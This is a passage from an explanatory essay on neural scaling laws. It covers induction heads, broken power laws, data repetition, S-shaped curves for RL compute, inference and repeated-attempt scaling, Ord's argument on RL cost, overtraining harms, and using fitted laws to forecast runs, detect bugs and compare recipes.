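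An induction head helps a model continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text. If token B followed token A earlier, the model raises the probability of B when A appears again. This takes two attention heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token into the next position, so the position holding B also records that A came before it. The second, the induction head, finds positions with a record of the current token, A, and copies the token it finds there. This mechanism works for any A and B, including random pairs that never occurred in the training data.

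Induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which is 1% or 2% of the way through a large model's training. To measure their effect, Olsson and colleagues compared the loss on the 50th token of a text with the loss on the 500th, where the model has more context. Before the induction heads formed, the loss on the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats lower. Afterwards it was about 0.4 nats lower, and the difference stayed there for the rest of training in models of many sizes.

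The average loss curve shows only a small bump, where it steepens for a while and then flattens again. Everywhere else in training, it gets steadily flatter. Losses on individual tokens change far more. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at finishing the name "Dursley", which appears repeatedly. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" both times before.

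The evidence that induction heads caused the improvement is strong in small models. Removing the heads from small attention-only models took away almost all of the benefit of the extra context. Single-layer models, which can't combine two heads in this way, showed neither the bump nor the improvement. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that one head could work as an induction head on its own, single-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier. For large models they had only correlations, in some cases from about 15 snapshots of a run, so something else that forms at the same time could have caused part of the gain.

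The size of the sudden drop in average loss depends on how many other skills the average covers. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), small transformers were trained only to pick the correct one of two labels shown earlier in the input. They first learned to guess between the two. Then the loss fell suddenly to nearly zero as the induction circuit formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%. Predicting ordinary text requires thousands of other skills, and a sudden gain in most of them, such as arithmetic, would be invisible in the average loss.

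End-point laws can also miss the change because it happens early in training. Hoffmann and colleagues' shortest runs used 5 billion tokens, so if their models developed induction heads on the same timetable, every end point came after the bump.

### Broken power laws

A single power law cannot represent a curve that changes slope. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed an equation that can:

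y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) × …

Here y is a measure of error and x is whatever is being scaled, such as parameters, data, compute or training steps. The equation starts as a power law with floor a and exponent c₀. Each further factor adds one break, a place where the line on logarithmic axes bends. d₁ is the location of the break, c₁ is the change in the exponent, and f₁ sets how gradual the bend is.

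Far below d₁, the factor is close to 1, so it has almost no effect. Far above d₁, it behaves like (x/d₁)^(−c₁), so the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. If that sum is negative, the error rises with scale, and a second break can make it fall again. This pattern, called double descent, occurs in real networks and in simple models that can be solved exactly. In *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026), a linear model's error falls as one power of the number of training examples while there are fewer examples than parameters. The error peaks when the two numbers are about equal, then falls as a different power.

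Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that a curve with enough breaks can fit anything, since each break adds three constants. They therefore test their equation by extrapolation, fitting it to the smaller values of x on each curve and checking its predictions at larger ones. Their equation made the best prediction on 69% of 72 image classification curves, compared with 14% for the next best equation. On 20 language curves, the figures were 75% and 10%.

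However, a count of wins doesn't show how large the margins were. In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison and added other sets of curves. The table gives the typical error of the extrapolations.

| Curves | Power law with a floor | Flat start, then a power law | Broken power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 for image classification | 8.2% | 4.2% | 4.1% |
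| 192 for language models | 5.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% |
| 16 with double descent | 11.4% | 9.1% | 4.7% |

On the image curves, the broken law is barely better than a simpler equation that allows for a flat start. It is clearly the best of the three for double descent, where the other two cannot bend upward. On the language-model curves it is the worst, probably because its extra constants fit noise in curves that have no break. So the objection is partly right, because the extra constants help only when a curve really bends and otherwise make the law worse.

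Even then, the fitted data must already include the break. Caballero and colleagues trained transformers to add four-digit numbers and found a sharp break at about 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples.

The equation itself shows why. Take a sharp break, with f₁ = 0.1 and c₁ = 1. Halfway to the break, the new factor has changed the error above the floor by about 0.01%. On a loss of 3 that is at most 0.0003 nats, well below the variation of 0.001 that Luo and colleagues saw between random seeds. With f₁ = 1, a very gradual break, the change at the same point would be 33%. Gradual bends give plenty of warning and sharp ones give almost none. (Sudden jumps in benchmark scores are a separate matter, because the way a test is scored can create them.)

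### When the unique data run out

The standard equation uses D for both the number of tokens processed and the amount of different text the model has seen. These are the same only if the model sees each piece of text once. Hoffmann and colleagues assumed a single pass, or epoch, when they derived their equation, and they claimed that their results hold across datasets only for training of at most one epoch. Chinchilla's own training departed slightly from a single pass, with 3.4 passes through its Wikipedia text and 1.24 through its largest collection of web pages.

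Once a training run repeats text, D can no longer stand for both the number of tokens processed and the amount of distinct text. Compute still grows with every token processed, but the model learns less from a repeated token than from a new one. The training loss also stops being a fair estimate of the loss on new text, since the model can lower it by memorizing. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a scaling law for this situation, in which each further repetition of the same text helps less than the one before.

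As a rough simplification, suppose that up to four passes over the data are as good as new text and any further passes are useless. With the 2022 constants, Chinchilla's data term of 0.163 could then fall to 0.111 but no lower, however long the training continued. As compute increased, the loss would follow the familiar law for a while and then level off well above the fitted floor. Extra compute would be better used on more parameters, because the model-size term could still shrink.

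The number of useful passes depends on the size of the dataset. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) analyzes repetition in linear regression and checks the result on language models trained on between 200 million and 2 billion different tokens, with up to 16 passes before a final one in which the learning rate decays. The number of passes at which repetition saturates grew with the logarithm of the dataset's size, so each tenfold increase in data adds roughly the same number of useful passes. That increase is modest, and the experiments were thousands of times smaller than the training of a frontier model, but a limit measured on a small dataset could be too low for a large one.

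### Bending at finite budgets

The bends described so far each have an identifiable cause, such as a schedule, a new circuit or a shortage of text. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) argues that scaling curves should bend even without such a cause, and that a single power law holds only at an unlimited budget, which real training never has.

They prove this for a mathematical model of learning in which the error due to limited size is a sum of three power laws with different exponents. The effect is easier to see with two. If half of the error falls with exponent 0.5 and half with exponent 0.2, the total error at first falls with exponent 0.35, the average of the two. After a tenfold increase in size, the fast half has shrunk to 32% of its original value and the slow half to 63%. The slow part now makes up two thirds of the total, so the overall exponent has dropped to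 0.30. It keeps falling toward 0.2 but never reaches it. A mixture of training texts has a similar effect, because the types of text that a model learns quickly soon stop contributing and the slow ones dominate later.

The compute-optimal split drifts for the same reason. Zhao and Ren prove that the size exponent changes with the budget at a rate proportional to how widely the underlying exponents vary. If the underlying exponents were all equal, the size exponent would be constant, as in the standard equation. They also derive a way to distinguish this drift from the false curvature that appears when a study keeps settings such as the learning rate fixed across scales.

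Their measurements are narrower in scope. They reanalyzed existing results, including those from Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the 245 runs that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered from the 2022 paper. On Pythia, their method predicted held-out results with an average error of 5.9%, or 10.2% for the versions trained on text with duplicates removed. On the 2022 data, fitting only the small runs gave an estimated size exponent of 0.67. Two versions of their correction lowered it to 0.56 and 0.53, close to the 0.51 that Besiroglu and colleagues got from nearly all the runs. These corrections removed 57% and 76% of the loss caused by dividing large compute budgets badly.

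That is useful to anyone planning a large run from small ones, and it fits the curved frontier that Hoffmann and colleagues noticed in 2022 and left for later work. It is weaker evidence about the cause. The proofs treat the errors from limited size and limited data as separate, and they connect the model to next-token prediction only when the predictions are already close to the best possible. Several kinds of curve could also bend similarly over the range of these runs. Zhao and Ren point out that sums of power laws are very hard to tell apart over a narrow range, and that a little noise in the losses can lead to large errors beyond that range.

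## Do pre-training, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning follow the same law?

The laws so far all describe pre-training, but developers now also spend a lot of compute on RL and inference. People often speak of "scaling" as if one trend covered all three. The argument against this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Pre-training, RL and inference differ in their objective, their source of data and the outcome that researchers measure.
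2. A fitted law describes only the quantities in the fit.
3. So neither the constants nor the functional form of one phase's law need carry over to another.

Pre-training, reinforcement learning (RL) and longer reasoning use compute in different ways. Pre-training uses a fixed collection of text and scores the model's prediction of every token. In RL, the model generates its own training data by attempting problems, so the data change as the model improves. It usually gets a single reward at the end of each attempt, depending on whether the answer was correct. Longer reasoning doesn't change the model's parameters. Researchers usually measure both RL and longer reasoning by the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. On hard problems the pass rate starts near zero, and it can't exceed 100%, so its curve has to flatten at both ends.

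Whether a scaling law appears can depend on the measure. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to play two video games. The average game score was hard to extrapolate because reward size does not track learning smoothly. They then compared every pair of trained players and gave each an Elo rating, as in chess. The best rating rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and this trend extrapolated well to runs with up to 100 times more compute. In one of the games, though, the best model size did not always grow with compute, and they argue that arbitrary RL environments need not have scaling laws.

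The second premise is close to a definition, but it rules out less than it seems to, because a law for one quantity also helps to predict quantities linked to it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, then used RL to teach them chess puzzles. Models with a lower loss on the games scored higher on the puzzles after RL. The rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.93 to 0.99 and was strongest after the most RL.

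So the conclusion is only that the laws may differ, and it takes experiments to find out whether they do.

### An S-shaped law for RL

The largest public experiment on this is Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on math problems. The pass rate on 1,000 problems held back from training followed an S-shaped curve:

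R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C is the compute spent on RL alone, and Cmid is the value of C at which half of the total gain is reached. B sets how steeply the pass rate rises.

The researchers first tried a power law. Fitted to data from the longest run, between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean solving every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the ceiling to 0.74. The S-curve gave 0.645 with either starting point, and the run did level off near 0.65.

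The two equations are more closely related than this makes them sound. When C is far above Cmid, the S-curve becomes

R ≈ A − D/C^B

where D is a constant. The failure rate, 1 − R, then falls as a power law toward a floor of 1 − A, just as pre-training loss falls toward E. The exponents are very different, however. B was about 2 for their best recipe, so late in a run, doubling the compute removes about three quarters of the remaining gap to the ceiling. In pre-training, doubling the compute removes about a tenth of the loss above the floor. RL on a fixed model and a fixed set of problems gets close to its limit quickly, and the limit can be low.

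Some design choices moved that limit. Computing the model's last layer with higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, because the program that generates answers and the program that trains on them had been giving slightly different probabilities. Changing the loss function that turns rewards into parameter updates also raised the limit, as did using larger batches, using a larger model and allowing up to 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000. Other choices mostly changed how fast the model approached the limit. The clearest example was updating the model while it was still generating answers, which kept the chips from sitting idle.

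Choices that affect the ceiling can't be cleanly separated from those that affect efficiency, because the ceiling depends on the whole recipe and one component can make another unnecessary. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and then put back the old choices one at a time. Most of these versions reached nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in efficiency. Even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it still helped a larger one.

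The curve extrapolated well, but only by a factor of two or three, compared with a factor of a hundred in the video games. A fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run predicted the pass rate at 100,000 GPU-hours, and for a larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the pass rate at 45,000.

### Why a steep start says little about the ceiling

The S-curve is easiest to study in a simplified form, with R₀ = 0 and B = 1:

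score = A/(1 + Cmid/C)

The table compares three invented recipes.

| GPU-hours | A = 0.6, Cmid = 1,000 | A = 0.9, Cmid = 1,500 | A = 0.5, Cmid = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.055 | 0.056 | 0.083 |
| 1,000 | 0.300 | 0.360 | 0.333 |
| 10,000 | 0.545 | 0.783 | 0.476 |
| 100,000 | 0.594 | 0.887 | 0.498 |

With a ceiling of 0.6, going from 1,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours adds 0.25 to the score, and the next tenfold increase adds only 0.05. This slowdown can't be predicted from the early part of the curve. Far below Cmid the score is roughly (A/Cmid) × C, so a short run is enough to estimate the ratio of A to Cmid but not either value separately. The first two recipes have the same ratio, and their scores at 100 GPU-hours differ by less than 0.002. The recipe with a ceiling of 0.5 scores highest at first but lowest in the end. Khatri and colleagues saw the same reversal with batch size, where small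 batches led early and large ones overtook them.

The middle of the curve is also misleading because it is nearly straight on a logarithmic compute axis. The first recipe climbs from 0.14 to 0.45 between 300 and 3,000 GPU-hours. A straight line through those points predicts 0.76 at 30,000 GPU-hours, but the true value is 0.58.

### Three equations for the same kind of curve

Many RL runs stop well before the ceiling, so researchers often fit the straight line anyway. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the straight line with the S-curve. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with RL, once on math alone and once on math and code, and fitted both equations to the first 200 steps. Both explained more than 99% of the variation on average. When they nearly doubled the compute, the math run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run with added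 code bent toward the S-curve. Predictions were dependable for math but much less so for coding and planning tasks. They also show mathematically that, over a short enough range, both equations approximate the same simple model of learning, so researchers can't use a good fit to choose between them.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, got good fits from a power law. They used models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, and measured the failure rate on held-out math problems. It fell as a power of RL compute, with an exponent that depends on the number of parameters, N:

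exponent = Kmax/(1 + N₀/N)

Larger models therefore learn faster, but the advantage levels off at Kmax, and in these experiments it grew little beyond 32 billion parameters. The law, with constants fitted to the smaller models, predicted the learning curve of the 72-billion-parameter model. It has no floor, so like the 2020 law for pre-training it must fail eventually. Unlike in the standard pre-training equation, its exponent changes with model size.

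The same experiments show that repeating data affects RL differently from pre-training. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed and reused a smaller set of problems. Up to 25 passes through the set did no significant harm, but 100 passes led to overfitting. In pre-training, each repetition of the same text helps less than the one before. RL may tolerate repetition better because the model writes new solutions each time it attempts a problem, so the training data are partly new.

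An RL compute budget is also divided differently from a pre-training budget. For a given model, the sampling compute is the number of problems in each batch times the attempts per problem times the number of updates. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how best to divide this compute. As the budget grew, the best number of attempts per problem rose and then levelled off at a point that depended on the model and the difficulty of the problems. Extra attempts made the model more reliable on easy problems it could already solve, and they were needed on hard problems to find any correct solution to learn from. The training settings also had to change with difficulty, because those that kept training stable on easy problems made it unstable on hard ones.

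### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A model's accuracy often rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens it uses to reason before answering. The philosopher Toby Ord collected examples from OpenAI and Anthropic models in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). On AIME, a math competition, using 100 times as many tokens typically raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. For some models and benchmarks, accuracy levels off earlier or rises at a different rate. The linear trend can only be the middle of an S-curve, since accuracy has a maximum.

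RL is a large part of why longer reasoning works. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with Sonnet 3.6, from which it was probably derived. With the same number of tokens, Sonnet 3.7 was only slightly better. But it could make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, and most of its improvement came from the extra tokens.

Repeated attempts follow a different law. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k, much faster than a power law. For p = 10%, that chance is 35% after 10 attempts and 0.5% after 50.

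But a benchmark contains problems of varying difficulty, and the easy ones are soon solved. The remaining failures depend on how many problems have a p close to zero. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts would be exactly 1/(k + 1), which is close to a power law with an exponent of 1. More very hard problems would make the exponent smaller. With an exponent of 1, halving the failures takes twice as many attempts, and with an exponent of 0.25 it takes 16 times as many. This assumes that something, such as a program that checks proofs, can recognize a correct answer.

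### Why the slope depends on earlier training

Levi worked out how training affects this exponent in the linear model that also shows double descent. Each example has a true average answer plus random noise, and the amount of noise varies widely between examples. An attempt succeeds if a random draw of the noisy answer lands close enough to the model's prediction.

Repeated failure can then have two causes. The example may be so noisy that draws rarely land close to anything. This gives an exponent β, which depends only on the examples. Or the model's prediction may be far from the true average, so that nearly every draw misses it. This gives a second exponent, γ, which is inversely proportional to the model's test error. With many attempts the harder obstacle dominates, so the exponent that a researcher would observe is the smaller of the two:

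observed exponent = min(β, γ)

Suppose β is 1 and γ starts at 0.25. Training that halves the test error raises γ to 0.5, and halving the error again raises it to 1. Halving the failures through repeated attempts takes 16 times as many attempts at first, 4 times as many after the first round of training, and twice as many after the second. More training after that still lowers the failure rate but no longer changes the slope. Levi concludes that compute should go into training until the slope stops improving, and into attempts afterwards.

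The prediction held in simulations and in two small tests, one on images that people label inconsistently and one on school math. But in the theoretical model behind it, only the last layer learns and the checker never makes a mistake. Better training also never makes repeated attempts less useful in that model, although RL sometimes does.

RL can raise a model's average chance of solving a problem on the first attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time, and after RL it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%. But with 1,000 attempts at each problem, it would almost certainly have solved both before RL, and afterwards it would solve only the first.

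Cheng, Huang and colleagues found this pattern in most of their comparisons, especially in math. One exception was a planning task called BoxNet, where the original model rarely succeeded. RL raised the success rate there from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. The researchers also classified the solution strategies in 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions. After RL the model used fewer strategies per question, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24, yet 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the original model's 16 answers. This doesn't prove RL created those strategies, since the original model might have produced them with more samples. The measured benefit of RL therefore depends on how many attempts the test allows.

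### Ord's argument about the cost of RL

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it published two charts of accuracy on AIME, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Both trends were roughly straight lines on a logarithmic compute axis, but Ord noticed that the slope for RL was half as steep. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later chart for OpenAI's o3 fits this, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

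As a general rule, ten times the RL compute would improve performance about as much as three times the inference compute. Ord uses this to estimate how much RL would match one generation of GPT models. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times more pre-training compute, and earlier estimates held that matching such an increase takes about 1,000 times the inference compute. Since RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, matching it through RL alone would take 1,000,000 times the RL compute. Ord thinks this fits with how little RL has to learn from, since a reward for a long answer carries far less information than a next-token prediction for every word.

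Scaling up RL was still worthwhile at first because developers had been using almost no compute for it. If RL compute goes from 1% of pre-training compute to 10%, total training compute rises by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. In October 2025, Ord expected perhaps one more tenfold increase before cheap RL scaling ended. A November version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, allows for a tenfold or hundredfold increase. After that, he argues, gains would have to come mostly from longer reasoning, which requires more compute every time someone uses the model.

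The arithmetic about the small starting base is sound, though developers could use that advantage only once. The argument from the slope is weaker. With the B of about 2 in ScaleRL, going from 20% to 80% of the available gain takes only 4 times the compute, while Ord's slope implies 10,000 times for a similar improvement. The first figure describes progress toward a particular recipe's ceiling and the second describes accuracy on a competition, so they measure different things, but RL clearly has no single slope.

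The slope also depends on the model that RL starts from. In the chess experiments, each tenfold increase in RL compute raised the score more when the model had seen more pre-training data, and Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on math. In the ScaleRL experiments, the larger model overtook the smaller one using a sixth as much RL compute. The factor of 1,000,000 applies only if RL grows and everything else stays the same. Commenters on Ord's essay also replied that developers have a strong incentive to look for more efficient methods instead of scaling up an inefficient one a millionfold.

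The conversion into GPT generations is the least certain step. One of the two estimates behind it comes from a study of board games, and doubling the orders of magnitude to get the RL figure also doubles any error in them. If a hundredfold increase in training were equivalent to a 300-fold increase in inference instead of a 1,000-fold one, the equivalent increase in RL would be about 100,000-fold instead of 1,000,000-fold.

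### How use changes the best model

The compute-optimal split counts only training. If the finished model also processes T tokens in use, the total compute is about

6ND + 2NT

Under the refitted 2022 constants, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, like Chinchilla, has the same predicted loss as one with 35 billion parameters and about 3.6 trillion tokens. The smaller model takes 30% more compute to train but half as much per token to run. Its total compute becomes lower after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use, which is a billion requests of 2,500 tokens each. A model that reasons at length reaches that number of tokens in fewer requests.

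Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, reached the same conclusion for a demand of about a billion requests. They also trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. But laws fitted only at ordinary ratios overestimated the benefit of the extra tokens, so the example above probably makes the smaller model look slightly better than it is.

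Repeated attempts also favor smaller models. A small model is less likely to succeed on each attempt, but it can make more attempts with the same compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) combines the 2022 Chinchilla equation with an estimate of the chance of success over several attempts. When the compute budget covers those attempts as well as training, the best model is much smaller than Chinchilla's rule suggests and is trained on far more tokens per parameter.

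RL compute changes the pre-training plan less, at least in chess. Shen and colleagues used their fitted law to find the best split of a total compute budget between pre-training and RL. The best share for RL rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. The best ratio of pre-training tokens to parameters stayed close to the Chinchilla ratio. With small budgets, starting RL early on a weak model wasted compute, because the extra RL did not make up for the worse starting point.

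### When more pre-training makes later training harder

Very long pre-training may harm a model in a way that the loss does not show. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters and published snapshots from throughout its training. The snapshot at 3 trillion tokens was better than the one at 2.3 trillion, but it was worse after both had been through instruction tuning, which is further training that teaches a model to follow requests. It then scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions and about 2% lower on a set of science questions, roughly the level of a snapshot with half as much pre-training.

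To find out why, they trained much smaller models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the finished parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. With enough noise, extra pre-training at first improved the disturbed model and then made it worse. Tuning, which also changes the parameters, had a similar effect. Smaller tuning steps postponed the problem but also limited what the model could learn. The OLMo snapshots came from a single run, so they also differed in learning rate, which might have explained the result. But each small model had its own complete learning-rate schedule, and the effect still appeared.

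Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such harm at up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model, so they may not have trained long enough for the harm to appear. The risk is therefore greatest for small models with very long training, which are the best choice when inference compute is counted.

In the chess and math experiments, longer pre-training made RL work better, which seems to conflict with Springer and colleagues' results. But the language model in those experiments was trained on at most 200 tokens per parameter, less than a tenth of the amount at which OLMo-1B got worse, and Springer and colleagues did not test RL. Neither study shows what happens when RL starts from a small model trained on thousands of tokens per parameter.

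## Why is a pattern with unstable constants still useful?

Each use of a scaling law requires only part of it to stay the same. To predict the result of a larger run, a laboratory needs to keep its training recipe fixed. To compare two recipes, it needs to fit both laws in the same way. To study what causes the pattern, researchers need the pattern to recur, but its constants can vary.

### Predicting a larger run

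The best-known forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). A run of that size is too expensive to tune by trial and error, so OpenAI wanted to know in advance what it would get. It trained smaller models by the same method, none with more than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted

L = aC^b + c

This is the usual scaling law with compute as the only variable, where b is negative and c is the loss floor. OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any of that run's results, and the final loss was very close to the curve. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the smallest models in the comparison used about ten billion times less compute than GPT-4. The smaller runs therefore covered about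 six orders of magnitude of compute, and the forecast extrapolated four more.

The constants in OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 only had to hold for OpenAI's own training runs. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, architecture or data, and constants from another laboratory, fitted to different text and tokens, would not have helped it make the forecast. The forecast did require the large run to follow the same recipe as the small ones, including the same rules for adjusting settings with size, since a good learning rate for a small model may be a bad one for a large model.

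Outsiders can check very little of this, but *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) describes a more open test. The researchers trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three datasets. They predicted the loss of a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens and a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion, using experiments that took 300 times less compute. The second model had about 640 training tokens per parameter, 32 times the usual ratio.

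OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

One objection is that we mostly hear about the forecasts that worked. A laboratory has little reason to publish a miss, and Kaplan writes that laboratories rarely share loss data of this kind. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, calls it common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years before 2026. If that is right, the published record makes large runs look more dependable than they are. The objection doesn't apply to a laboratory judging its own forecasts, because it knows about its own failures. Outsiders can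 still see that the pattern recurs in open families of models, but they can't work out how often forecasts at the frontier succeed.

### Finding a fault in a run

A laboratory that trusts its curve can also use it to check a large training run for problems. Suppose small runs predict a final loss of 2.30 and the large run ends at 2.33. Luo and colleagues found that changing the random seed moved the loss by about 0.001, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 0.03. Either the extrapolation was wrong, or the large run differs from the small ones because of something like a badly chosen learning rate, damaged data or a bug.

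A loss well below the line is also suspicious, because a bug may be leaking a little of the text the model is supposed to predict into its input. Small models often lack the capacity to use the leaked text, so the bug goes unnoticed until a large model's loss drops sharply.

Waiting for a training run to finish is expensive, but in *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a way to check a run before it ends. They divide a model's loss at every step by its final loss and plot the result against the fraction of training completed. Curves from models of very different sizes fall almost on top of one another if the models share a learning-rate schedule, a ratio of tokens to parameters, and an optimizer timescale (roughly, the fraction of training over which the optimizer averages its updates). The final loss isn't known during the run, so they estimate it by choosing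 the value that best aligns the curve with the smallest model's between 25% and 50% of training.

This helped them find a fault while training a model with 1.8 billion parameters. The model's smoothed training loss rose visibly only after 90% of the run, but comparing it with the curve of a 500-million-parameter model showed that it had been drifting since about 60%. The job had restarted on a new allocation of hardware at that point, whereas a problem starting at 90% would have led them to look for repetitive data late in training. They repeated the run with different batch sizes and traced the drift to a numerical fault in the code that computes the loss, which appeared only when the hardware processed data in portions of certain sizes. After they fixed it and restarted from before the drift, the new run followed the reference curve closely.

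A departure from the shared curve isn't always caused by a bug. Some of the larger models also left the curve late in training, but only their loss on the training text fell too fast. Their loss on held-out text kept following the curve, which suggests the models were memorizing the training text.

These curves line up only when the settings are right, so there is some truth in the objection that a straight line shows the skill of the engineers, who tune their recipes until they get one. OpenAI built its training system to scale predictably, and OpenAI's report applies the power law to "properly-trained" models. That would be circular if "properly" meant "on the line". *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) reports that badly scaled settings can visibly break the match between curves even when they barely worsen the fitted law.

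This objection hardly matters for prediction and diagnosis, because engineers want a predictable process and it is fine if they made it predictable themselves. The pattern can also still help in the search for causes, because tuning normally aims for the lowest loss at each size, and that does not force the lowest losses at ten different sizes onto a line. The objection is more serious for comparisons, since a recipe with months of tuning will probably beat one with none, even if the underlying idea is no better.

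### Comparing two recipes

Training one model with each recipe shows which is better at that size. Fitting a law to each also shows how the advantage changes with size. The usual measure is the compute that the old recipe would have needed to match the new one. If the loss above the floor is K/C^p for the old recipe and K′/C^p′ for the new one, and both have the same floor, the old recipe needs

C_old = (K/K′)^(1/p) × C^(p′/p)

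This is a fixed multiple of C when the exponents are equal, and a growing one when the new exponent is larger.

The table compares two hypothetical recipes with an old one whose exponent is 0.154. One hypothetical recipe lowers the coefficient by 10%. The other raises the exponent to 0.17 and performs the same as the old recipe at 10^21 FLOP. Each entry is C_old divided by C.

| Compute (FLOP) | Coefficient 10% lower | Exponent raised to 0.17 |
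|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.0 | 0.79 |
| 10^21 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 10^22 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 10^24 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 10^26 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

The recipe with the better exponent performs worse than the old one at 10^20 FLOP, so a laboratory that tested only at that scale would reject it. It overtakes the other new recipe just below 10^24 FLOP.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a similar example, also with invented numbers. A mixture of experts, an architecture that uses only part of the network on each token, might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. If the old exponent is 0.154, the new one would be about 0.171.

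With such a recipe, the measured gain depends on how much compute is used. In Davidson's example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another, with better algorithms, with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the old algorithms would take 10^26 FLOP, so the gain is about 3.3-fold. But if the company used the new algorithms with only 10^25 FLOP, the old ones might need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain. Both figures are correct, but the first includes the benefit of the larger budget.

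None of this requires the true constants. If both fits overstate compute by the same factor, for example, the error cancels in the ratio, but an error in only one fit remains. The ratio also depends on the equation. In a survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules*, nearly all studies that fit a power law with no floor find an exponent of about 0.05 for loss against compute. Under such a law, a recipe that lowers the loss by 1% has the same effect as using about 1.2 times the compute. Under the 2022 law, which has a floor, the figure is about 1.7 times at Chinchilla's budget. The fitted law also varies with the range of compute and the choice of curves (*Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*, 2025). A fair comparison therefore uses the same test text, the same range of runs, the same equation and a similar amount of tuning.

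Using the same test text doesn't help much if the recipes use different training data, because the text may resemble one training set more than the other. Patel and Han (2026) had this problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, where they combined model recipes and datasets from different years. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, although the results were noisier.

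### From a regularity to its causes

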